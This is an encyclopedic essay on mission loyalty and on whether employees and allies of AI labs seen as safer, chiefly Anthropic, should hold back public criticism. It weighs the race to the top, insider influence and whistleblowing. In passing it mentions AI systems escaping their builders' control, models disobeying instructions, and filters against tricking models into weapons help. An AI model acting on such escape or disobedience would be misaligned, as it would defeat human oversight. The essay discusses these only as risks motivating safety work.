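# Mission loyalty and reluctance to criticize an AI lab seen as the safer developer

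## Background: labs regarded as safer, and what their staff can do when they disagree

Mission loyalty is commitment to the goal an organization was founded to pursue, rather than to the organization itself. At several AI companies, that goal is to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and many of the early staff joined because they feared one. Some of these employees, and some of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work with them, regard one company as more responsible than its rivals. When they think that company has made a mistake, they may not say so publicly, because they do not want to weaken it, give its rivals and the opponents of AI regulation material to use, or lose their say in its decisions. Other people with the same fear think this silence makes a catastrophe more likely.

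In this debate, a *safer lab* is an AI developer whose staff or allies believe, rightly or wrongly, that it handles the risks better than its rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main current example, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the main earlier one. *Held-back criticism* is an objection that a person believes is sound but chooses not to make in public.

### Frontier labs and safety frameworks

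A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Staff at these labs mostly fear two things, which DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis described to Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. People with bad intentions could use a very powerful system to do harm, such as finding toxins instead of cures. The system could also escape its builders' control as it becomes more autonomous. Hassabis thought the danger was significant, though nobody yet knew enough to put a number on it. Anthropic's leaders even warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

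A safety framework is a lab's published policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable. Typically, the lab names abilities it would consider dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. It also commits to having certain protections in place before going further, such as tighter security around the model's files or limits on what users can get from the model. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023 and rewritten in 2026. A framework gives worried employees a definite standard to cite when they object, but that standard is weaker than it looks because the company that has to meet it also wrote it and can change it.

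### How the reputation moved

DeepMind was the first lab to be regarded as safer. Shane Legg, who founded the London company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, had told an interviewer that human extinction would probably happen, that technology would likely play a part in it, and that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an estimated $400 million and agreed as part of the deal to set up a safety and ethics review board, according to a press article that Currier (2014) reposted. People who worried about AI welcomed the board. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, praised it as a positive step.

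Outsiders learned little about the board. According to an article that a blog reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018), the Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on the board and what it discussed, but by January 2017 it had only one answer on the record. Hassabis had said at a press conference a year earlier that the board had convened and that it was "progressing very well". In 2014, Hassabis had also obtained a pledge from Google that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, which Google has since also dropped. When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis said no. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that comparable models were now freely available to anyone, and that DeepMind still weighed benefits against harms as it always had. That position on military AI is defensible, but it differs from the 2014 pledge.

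OpenAI's founders conceived of it as an alternative to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI no matter what, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", the distributed version of the future that "seems the safest". By November, according to an email OpenAI later published, he was planning bylaws that would require researchers to get the board's consent before releasing technology that might endanger humanity, and he meant to refer to the rule in their employment contracts.

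In its public announcement in December, OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit that would not need to make money and could therefore put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the press release that day, including its hope that AI would spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's site has "as possible", without "safely".

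OpenAI's 2018 charter went further than anything DeepMind had obtained from Google. It declared that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the promise. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed this promise among the company's safeguards, along with a cap on shareholders' returns.

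OpenAI has since dropped both the promise and the original language. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit company. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026 without the commitment to step aside. Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so that no one holds the ring. That position is hard to reconcile with handing the lead to one careful rival.

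By then the reputation had long since passed to Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 under the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Explaining his reasons to Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei said that after building the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI came to believe two things more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that computing power alone would not give the models good values, so safety needed separate work.

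Amodei's later explanations focus more on people. In a Bloomberg interview covered in Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), he asked why anyone would argue with someone whose vision they do not share and whom they do not trust. He had written more bluntly in private notes from his time at OpenAI, which Tech Brew quotes from a New Yorker investigation, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology, though some said personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part.

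Safety was probably a real motive for Anthropic's founders, but probably not the only one. The founders gain from the official story, so independent evidence is useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarizes reporting by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, who has no such stake. She found plenty of evidence for the safety motive, alongside slights, power struggles and a feeling of being overlooked. Altman has partly conceded the point about safety. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes" do not really fit with much traditional AI-safety work, a remark also reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

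The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same argument, that powerful AI was coming, the people in front were not the right ones to build it, and better people therefore had to get to the front themselves. In line with this argument, OpenAI's charter states that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Anthropic has turned the argument into a strategy, the "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their standards.

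The reputation for being the safer lab has changed hands twice in about a dozen years, and both earlier holders gave up commitments that had helped them earn it. This history matters to someone deciding how loyal to be, because a person who joined OpenAI in 2016 for its mission and stayed loyal to the company would have ended up following a direction they had not agreed to. Anthropic's hold on the reputation is now in dispute as well. Nolan describes former allies breaking with the company as it went public. One of them, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed", though this is one man's account of his acquaintances.

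### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for what staff can do when they disagree with their lab come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how firms, parties and states find out that they are getting worse, and what makes them recover. Customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Exit is simple, but managers learn little from it except that somebody has gone. Voice lets them learn the reasons, but it takes more effort and works only if someone with power listens.

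Easy exit can weaken voice by stripping an organization of its best critics. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first when it falls, and they are often the people who would have complained most effectively. But voice also depends on some possibility of exit, because managers can safely ignore a critic who has no way of leaving.

Hirschman treats loyalty as an attachment that makes leaving harder, so loyal members exit later than indifferent ones would. Loyalty can also strengthen voice, because members who stay and believe they can help put things right have good reason to speak up. A threat to leave also means more when it comes from a loyal member. But Hirschman allowed that some members are too attached to notice the decline, and that others stay and say nothing in the hope that somebody else will act.

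Staff who hold back criticism have stayed at the lab, but whether they still use their voice depends on what they do inside it. They may have *inside influence*, the power to change a lab's decisions that comes from working there or having its leaders' trust. They may also keep putting off an objection to protect that influence, which James Thomson called the effectiveness trap.

Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organization and still be affected by what it does. Someone who resigns from a political party, for example, still has to live in the country it governs. Similarly, an engineer who leaves an AI lab for fear of a global catastrophe would still be exposed to that catastrophe. This gives some employees who would otherwise leave a reason to stay, and gives former employees a reason to keep speaking up.

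Anthropic's founding followed Hirschman's sequence closely. Amodei and other researchers went to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out, and left only after that failed, according to a New York Times report quoted in Willison's *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided and feuding*. The report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the attempt. Similarly, in 2026, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google, tried to stop the company from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, and resigned when he failed (*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*). Hassabis gave up the top job at Google DeepMind that August, but *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking who said nobody had forced him out.

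OpenAI after 2021 looks like an example of the drain Hirschman described. Its most safety-minded critics left, and the company later disbanded teams that worked on safety. The departures may have contributed to the disbanding, or the same leadership may have caused both.

### Loyal to the mission or to the lab

*Lab loyalty* is commitment to the company, its leaders and its success. People at a safer lab usually don't need to distinguish it from mission loyalty. If the lab has to be at the forefront of AI for the mission to succeed, as OpenAI's charter holds, then whatever helps the lab also helps the mission.

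Loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the lab would conflict if OpenAI had to keep its charter's promise to step aside. Suppose OpenAI's staff accept that a rival is careful and shares their values, and the rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. An employee loyal to the mission would want OpenAI to stop competing and put its people to work for the rival, while one loyal to the lab would want to catch up and win. Both could have the same evidence and the same sincere fear of a catastrophe.

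Staff face a milder version of this choice when they have an objection that would embarrass the lab. Someone loyal to the lab already has a reason to keep quiet, whatever they believe about AI risk, but someone loyal to the mission has that reason only if they also believe that a weaker lab makes the world more dangerous, which is a factual claim that could be false.

### Four causes of silence

An outsider who hears nothing from a lab's staff learns very little, because quite different situations produce the same quiet.

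Some people stay silent for the sake of the mission. Others have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promise not to criticize a company. They may be eager to talk but unable to afford the financial consequences.

Money and career concerns can also discourage criticism. Nolan puts Anthropic's value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and closer to $1 trillion soon afterwards. An employee with shares could lose a lot of money if their criticism caused a scandal. Employees without shares still have to answer to a manager, and may hope to work elsewhere in a small industry. People outside the company can feel similar pressure if its investors fund them. OpenAI's founders evidently anticipated this problem, since they promised in the charter to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

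Finally, many people don't criticize their lab because they agree with it. They may know things the critics don't, and have concluded that the lab's decision was right. It would be unfair to count them among those who hold back criticism.

Telling these causes of silence apart means asking whether the person would speak if the contract lapsed or if they had sold their shares, and whether they would denounce the same decision if a rival had made it. Few outsiders can answer these questions, and the causes overlap, since a researcher can be sincerely worried about the mission and also hold a lot of stock. But the argument that silence protects the mission justifies only the silence people keep for that reason, so it doesn't support a gag clause.

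### What counts as criticism

"Criticizing the lab" covers acts with very different consequences, partly because their targets differ. An objection can concern a single decision, as Turner's did, or the lab as a whole, as when Amodei and his colleagues told OpenAI's board that its chief executive had to go. It can also concern the industry. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build even more powerful AI, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. One of them, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September over safety, addressed the crowd.

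Staff can also choose whether to raise an objection with colleagues, with officials such as regulators and legislators, or in public. Someone who refuses to object in public may still do so among colleagues every day. Anthropic's leaders encourage that split. Fortune reports that Amodei has said he is "unfiltered" with his staff and wants to acknowledge problems openly in front of them, while the defensive style of communication "often is necessary in public". An employee of such a company can be blunt at work and silent outside it without feeling any contradiction. Talking to officials falls somewhere between, because it can involve an authority that the lab must obey but is much less likely to attract press coverage than public criticism.

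However, what staff write to colleagues can also reach the public. Amodei once called OpenAI "mendacious" in a post on the workplace messaging service Slack, and the word ended up in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried. Staff at a lab this closely watched have to allow for this whenever they write to each other.

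## The case for holding back criticism

Few people at safer labs have publicly defended keeping quiet about their lab's mistakes. More have explained why they work there, and their explanations contain most of the premises needed to defend silence. Two of the fullest explanations come from Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Carlsmith also worked there. Both joined Anthropic in 2025.

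Their reasons can support three separate arguments for restraint. Someone could reject two of these and still have a reason to stay silent.

### Criticism weakens the lab and helps its rivals

The argument about competition has five premises:

1. A catastrophe is less likely if the safer lab stays at the frontier than if it falls behind less careful rivals.
2. To stay there, the lab needs skilled staff, paying customers, investors' money and political goodwill.
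3. Public criticism from people who share the lab's goal costs it some of these.
4. Rivals pick up most of what the lab loses, so the industry as a whole hardly slows down.
5. The criticism doesn't improve the lab's behavior enough to make up for this.

If all five premises are true, the criticism makes a catastrophe more likely, and someone loyal to the mission should not publish it. Premise 1 matters most, because if the lab is only slightly safer than its rivals, losing some staff or customers to them barely changes the danger, and even a small improvement in the lab's behavior would outweigh the loss.

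Karnofsky has mostly defended premise 4. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he disagreed with the many people who fear AI and see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would prefer to slow down together but none dares to do so alone. He thinks too many developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He thinks these developers would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would like AI progress to slow, but he thinks this way of slowing it would do more harm than good.

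Anthropic has made the same argument officially. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have been a better description in 2019, when there were fewer developers and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed but doubted that the slowdown would have been large even then.

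All of this concerns a lab leaving the race, a much bigger loss than a critical essay is likely to cause. Karnofsky explains who would gain from Anthropic's losses, but premise 3 also needs evidence that criticism causes losses worth worrying about.

Criticism would most plausibly harm a safer lab through recruitment. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a lab with better staff than its rivals can afford to spend more on safety, and that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted it to do so. Criticism that persuaded such people not to join would therefore make the lab both less competitive and less careful. He suggested that eight or nine out of ten talented people focused on safety should work for the most responsible company they can find. If most of them went to the worst companies instead, being careful would no longer help a company hire.

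### The race to the top

The race to the top, by which Anthropic hopes to raise its rivals' standards, gives premise 1 much of its force.

The process starts when a careful lab adopts a safety measure that looks too expensive or awkward for a commercial product. The lab then does the tedious work of making it practical. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it harder to trick a model into helping with, for example, biological weapons. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), staff had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partners who offered the models on other platforms to use them too.

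Once the lab sells a competitive product with the measure in place, other companies can no longer easily call the measure impractical. They also have a reason to copy it, because researchers who care about safety would rather work for the company that has it. Legislators may then make it compulsory, which Karnofsky thinks is much easier when companies already use it.

Amodei gave examples from Anthropic's early years in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. He mentioned constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, which lets a developer tell Congress exactly what they are. He also said that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly afterwards, and the race began anyway.

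That outcome fits something Amodei wrote in an October 2026 public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. He said that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Karnofsky's interview helps explain why a safety-focused lab would want to stay competitive. Only a company with popular products can show that a safety measure works without driving customers away, and only one with very capable models can study how such models behave, in tests and in ordinary use, and share its findings. Politicians also want to hear from such companies about how a law would affect business. If Amodei is right that a lab that falls behind loses much of its influence over the others, criticism could do real harm when the lab's position is already weak.

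Safety frameworks are the best evidence that the race to the top works. Nearly all the major developers now have one, and Karnofsky says that requiring one is a good part of what the most promising AI laws do. But Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Karnofsky worked out the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they pitched it to companies before he had a job at one. He also concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. The record so far suggests that rivals will copy a careful lab when doing so takes little sacrifice, but there is little evidence of what they will do when it takes a lot.

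Wiblin pointed out that the theory also has a gap, since one reckless company with the best model could still cause the catastrophe even if most companies become more careful. Karnofsky replied that the side of law and order usually contains the rest when it has the great majority of resources, as police do with criminals. He expects the careful companies' AI systems to help detect and stop dangerous ones. But he admitted that this depends on the reckless companies being behind, which gives people who agree with him another reason to protect the safer lab's lead.

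Still, Karnofsky sees a role for public pressure on AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that media coverage of which companies take which precautions could affect how employees feel about their employers, and so help create a race to the top. His model was a campaign Open Philanthropy had funded for cage-free eggs, in which a handful of protesters could be enough to get a pledge from a food company. He thought AI companies would be harder to move, but that a similar approach could work. There seems to be little reason to apply this pressure only to the laggards. If allies never criticize the lab they consider safest, it only has to stay ahead of its rivals, however low their standards are.

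### Other people will use an insider's words

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic writes publicly that the company rushed its tests for dangerous biological knowledge. She wants better tests, but a rival's recruiter can quote her to argue that Anthropic is no more careful than anyone else, and a lobbyist can quote her to argue that a law requiring such tests would be pointless because even Anthropic can't do them properly.

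The second argument for restraint generalizes from cases like hers:

1. People give unusual weight to criticism from an insider, especially one who shares the lab's goals.
2. The insider can't control who repeats the criticism or how much of the context they leave out.
3. Rivals and opponents of AI regulation will use it for ends that the insider rejects.
4. The harm this does is greater than the good the criticism does.

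The argument depends most on premise 4, because the engineer's authority makes her useful to a regulator as well as to a lobbyist. A regulator who learned about the rushed tests might demand better ones, and it isn't obvious that the lobbyist would gain more from her statement.

The first premise is fairly safe. Sam Altman relied on it when he objected to a paper by Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, arguing that a board member's criticism carries a lot of weight. Carlsmith (2025) observes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that working at an AI company changes how the public receives and scrutinizes what a person says about AI, sometimes in ways that discourage them from speaking at all.

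Karnofsky and Carlsmith have both made the related argument that Anthropic could lose credibility by speaking out at the wrong time. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic's technical judgments about the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may be unusually credible because it is an industry leader. He therefore thinks it should spend its "crying danger" points wisely. Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours the example of requiring AI developers to get a government license, an idea that people in AI safety were briefly very enthusiastic about. He thinks that if Anthropic had supported it, there would still have been no licensing system, and the company would have lost a lot of credibility and future influence. This is a guess about something that never happened, and he stressed that he doesn't work on policy.

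The worry about credibility concerns false alarms. If a warning convinces nobody, people may ignore the next one. The engineer has a different problem, because her warning might convince people of something she doesn't believe. Saving credibility for important occasions is a good reason to wait for better evidence or not to publish every complaint, but it is a poor reason to withhold a serious objection that she can document, because that is an important occasion.

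### A public critic loses influence inside

The third argument is about what happens to the critic:

1. Labs make many of the decisions that matter for safety before outsiders hear about them.
2. Employees can change those decisions only if they learn about them in time and the people in charge trust them.
3. Leaders tell less to colleagues who criticize the lab in public, and listen to them less.
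4. An employee who stays quiet will use the resulting influence, and will achieve more with it than by speaking out.

Premise 4 carries the most weight, because an employee caught in the effectiveness trap has given up their public voice for nothing.

Karnofsky's work shows that an insider can change an important policy. He began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. As he recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he then spent about a year pushing for changes and led the work on the new version, which Anthropic released in February 2026. He could see things that were hard to see from outside, such as which requirements motivated staff and which seemed so unachievable that nobody knew where to begin.

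But the biggest change Karnofsky won was to drop the implied promise that Anthropic would pause on its own if it could not keep the risks low. He believes this was right for safety. It also freed the company from a commitment that could have cost it a great deal of money, so his success is little evidence of whether he could have won a change that was expensive for the company. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's essay mentioned arguing internally for commercially costly things, which is evidence that some staff try, but not that they succeed.

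The argument may be stronger at companies that care less about safety. Karnofsky cites *Ten people on the inside*, an essay in which Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research argues that very few people who care about safety could make a big difference within a company. If there are only ten of them, losing one matters a lot. Anthropic has many more, so if one employee there loses the leaders' trust, plenty of others still have it.

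### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is a useful test of these arguments because he explained it in detail, including the reasons against it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might come to seek power. Anthropic hired him to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's intended character and behavior.

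Carlsmith thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. It suited his skills, and he wanted to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance. He also took seriously an argument that the job might not matter much, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't prevent that. He replied that a model could also cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, and that the instructions affect other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

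He also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can do safety research on the most capable models and share it, publish evidence of alarming behavior, and support good regulation. He thought these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. But he noted that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he was wary of relying on the company to do good things at great cost to its business. He also thought a person could be right to work at a company that does harm overall, if their own work there does enough good.

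He has written that the chance of technology like Anthropic's destroying humanity's entire future is in the double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try with what we know now. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own today, because others would carry on. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

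Before he accepted the job, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say in public. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He still expected some social pressure, and said that if he could not write as much as he wanted, he would have a strong reason to leave. He wrote that he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic or to speak out every time he disagreed with it.

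That last position is much weaker than the case for holding back. Carlsmith claims the freedom to let some disagreements pass, which almost any employee would want, whereas the three arguments imply that he should let them pass even when he would prefer to speak. His essay is also some evidence against premise 3 of the argument about influence, since Anthropic's communications staff saw it before he published it and he still started the job. The evidence is limited because he criticized the whole industry's gamble and some of Anthropic's past conduct, rather than exposing a decision his new colleagues had just made.

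### What outsiders can't see

Another argument for restraint is that outside critics often lack the relevant facts. A lab may have test results, security problems or negotiations with officials that it can't reveal, and a decision that looks reckless from outside may look sensible to someone who knows about them.

The change to Anthropic's RSP illustrates this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the implied promise to pause, which the company dropped, was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If staff had declared that a model had crossed certain lines, the company would have had to pause or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't believe they made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Critics who had never taken part in those assessments could easily have missed this problem and seen the change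 as a straightforward weakening.

Outsiders can't check most claims of this kind, and a lab that was withholding nothing could make them just as easily. Karnofsky himself doesn't think people need inside information to judge a company. He told 80,000 Hours that there is plenty of public information for deciding which companies to trust, and that he would show a potential recruit about twenty things Anthropic has done.

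More importantly, this is mainly a reason for outsiders to be cautious. An employee who knows the confidential facts and still objects has already taken them into account, so the objection deserves more weight than an outsider's. The same caution applies to staff only when they criticize parts of the company they don't know well. Carlsmith, for instance, thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic had, but said he didn't know the details of its policy work.

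### Hostile criticism and changes of mind

Karnofsky has also argued that harsh reactions can make companies less honest. If every revision of a safety policy brings accusations of betrayal, people become afraid to admit mistakes and reluctant to change what isn't working. He thinks this was already happening to some extent with policies like the RSP. He had always expected to revise the first version, and writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred. A lab that expects this reaction might promise less, or drop a promise without explaining why.

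This is a reasonable concern, but critics had grounds for reading the policy as a firm promise. One person who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the RSP as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also expected the change to upset some readers, and this did not stop him from explaining it at great length. His argument is a good reason to judge a new policy on its merits and not to treat every change of mind as dishonest, but people can do both and still say publicly that the change was wrong.

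### Who has made these arguments in public

Karnofsky comes closest to defending silence under his own name. When Wiblin asked whether people at AI companies were hiding their fears, he said that some were, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes not. Many of them, he said, were prominent or worked on policy. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone suddenly said what they thought, it "might do some harm, might do some good", but would change almost nothing. He says openly that he finds the situation terrifying, and has noticed little effect from saying so. His view is a weak defense of restraint, because if speaking out changes so little, it can't do the lab much damage either.

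He has also argued publicly that rivals would gain if Anthropic withdrew, that a company can waste its credibility, and that a hostile climate discourages honesty. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before he worked at Anthropic, he listed a successful and careful AI lab among the four things humanity needs to get through the arrival of advanced AI. He is not neutral, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he tells people not to take his word for things.

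Dario Amodei has publicly defended the race to the top but has not asked critics to keep quiet for its sake. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day". But he was writing to an outside critic and didn't say whether he would welcome such criticism from his own staff.

None of Karnofsky, Carlsmith or Amodei has publicly argued that an employee with a sound and serious objection to Anthropic should withhold it to protect the company's lead. Mostly, other people attribute that reasoning to staff and allies, along with less flattering motives such as fear of losing access or funding. People who do hold back for the sake of the mission would have good reason not to say so, since admitting to unvoiced criticisms is itself damaging.

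## The case for public criticism, with or without conditions

Many people who want lab staff to speak up share the fears of those who stay quiet, and some also rank Anthropic above its rivals. The two groups disagree about how much trust a company should get for ranking higher. Some advocates of speaking up want staff to publish any serious objection. Others accept part of the case for restraint and would speak only in certain circumstances, such as when the company crosses a line they set in advance.

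### Outsiders depend on insiders for facts

Much of what matters about a lab's safety is confidential, so outsiders have reason to be careful about criticizing it. The same secrecy makes employees important critics, according to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They also argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former employees would be among the few people who could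 hold the companies to account.

California has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the state Senate describes as turning companies' voluntary commitments on testing and security into legal requirements. But a company can publish everything the law requires and still leave out things an employee would notice, such as testers running out of time.

Speaking publicly is hard, though, even for staff who want to do it. In a discussion of Zach Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* (2024), a list of requests to the company, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said he felt welcome to talk about his views and often did. But to avoid revealing anything confidential, he needed an independent public source for every claim, and he routinely ran comments past several colleagues before posting them. He guessed that most of his colleagues didn't bother because it was "absolutely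 exhausting" and because readers treat someone who misremembers a detail as a liar. He also called the AI safety community by far the most hostile one he spends time in, which he blamed on a loud minority. If he is right, some staff stay silent mainly because they are tired of arguing with strangers, rather than out of loyalty to the mission.

One reader replied that the conversation would be less stressful if Anthropic had a plan that was easier to defend. Another complained, more usefully, that when they criticized one of Anthropic's decisions, people kept answering that it wouldn't seem so bad to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes. The people who said this could never explain what was happening there.

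These reassurances may all have been sincere. But if staff mention their private knowledge only when it favors the company, outsiders get a biased sample, even though nobody has lied to them. Being equally reticent about good and bad news would be fair, but it would leave outsiders knowing even less, so people who want labs to be accountable would rather hear the bad news too.

### A safety reputation is a public claim

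Anthropic's reputation helps it recruit, and the race to the top relies on researchers preferring the company with the better safeguards, which they can do only if they can tell which company that is. When the people best placed to notice a lapse keep quiet about it, a company can keep attracting careful recruits after it has stopped being careful, and its rivals learn that a good reputation is easier to maintain than good safeguards. So someone who believes in the race to the top has a reason to want accurate criticism of the company that is winning it.

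Stein-Perlman's list gives examples of criticism that contradicts such a reputation. More than a year earlier, Anthropic had committed to setting up a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for finding flaws) or something similar for its models. It hadn't done so, and he wrote that it was the only frontier lab without a bug bounty of any kind. He later marked this item as done. He also wrote that Anthropic took credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint a majority of the company's board, without publishing enough to show that the Trust was effective. And he asked the company not to give people an exaggerated impression of its research into how models work internally.

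None of this was a scandal, and Stein-Perlman could write it without working at Anthropic, because a patient outsider can compare a company's promises with what it has published. But he hadn't seen the agreement that set out the Trust's powers, so he couldn't settle the question about the Trust. For that, he needed the company to publish the agreement or an insider to say whether the Trust worked.

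### Silence looks like approval

In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus warns that other people don't see staff who say nothing as neutral, though the staff may see themselves that way. Well-respected friends have told the blogger that whenever they don't criticize someone who works on AI safety, many people assume they are huge fans of that person. Brangus has met people who reason like this and found them hard to correct.

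The inference is weak, partly because many safety researchers have practical reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. They may need access to a model before release, or hope to work with the company later. Many have told Brangus that they deliberately criticize frontier labs less for this reason. Brangus says praise causes a similar problem, because people who see a safety researcher praise one decision by Anthropic tend to conclude that the researcher approves of the whole company, and Anthropic employees sometimes use such praise as evidence that the company is great.

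Brangus proposes that readers stop drawing these conclusions. If they did, nobody would have to speak merely to avoid a false impression. Until they do, a respected researcher who keeps quiet about a lab lends it some credibility, even unintentionally, and probably more if they have gone to work there. Carlsmith reduced this effect by publishing his doubts before he started at Anthropic, so readers of his essay can't mistake his presence there for full approval.

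Under this argument, staff can correct the impression that they agree with everything by saying once that they don't, without listing every objection. The case is harder when an employee develops a serious objection after making that general disclaimer. Readers who remember the disclaimer will know that the employee has some disagreements, but not that there is a new one they ought to worry about.

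### The lab most likely to listen

Stein-Perlman said he thought Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety and wrote to it because it was the most likely to listen to him. He added that a list for any other lab would contain most of the same requests and many more.

The usual defense of a safer lab, that its leaders care more about safety than their competitors do, is also a reason to criticize it. If the defense is true, an objection on safety grounds should have a better chance of persuading them. A campaigner with limited time might achieve more by writing to Anthropic than to a company that would ignore the letter.

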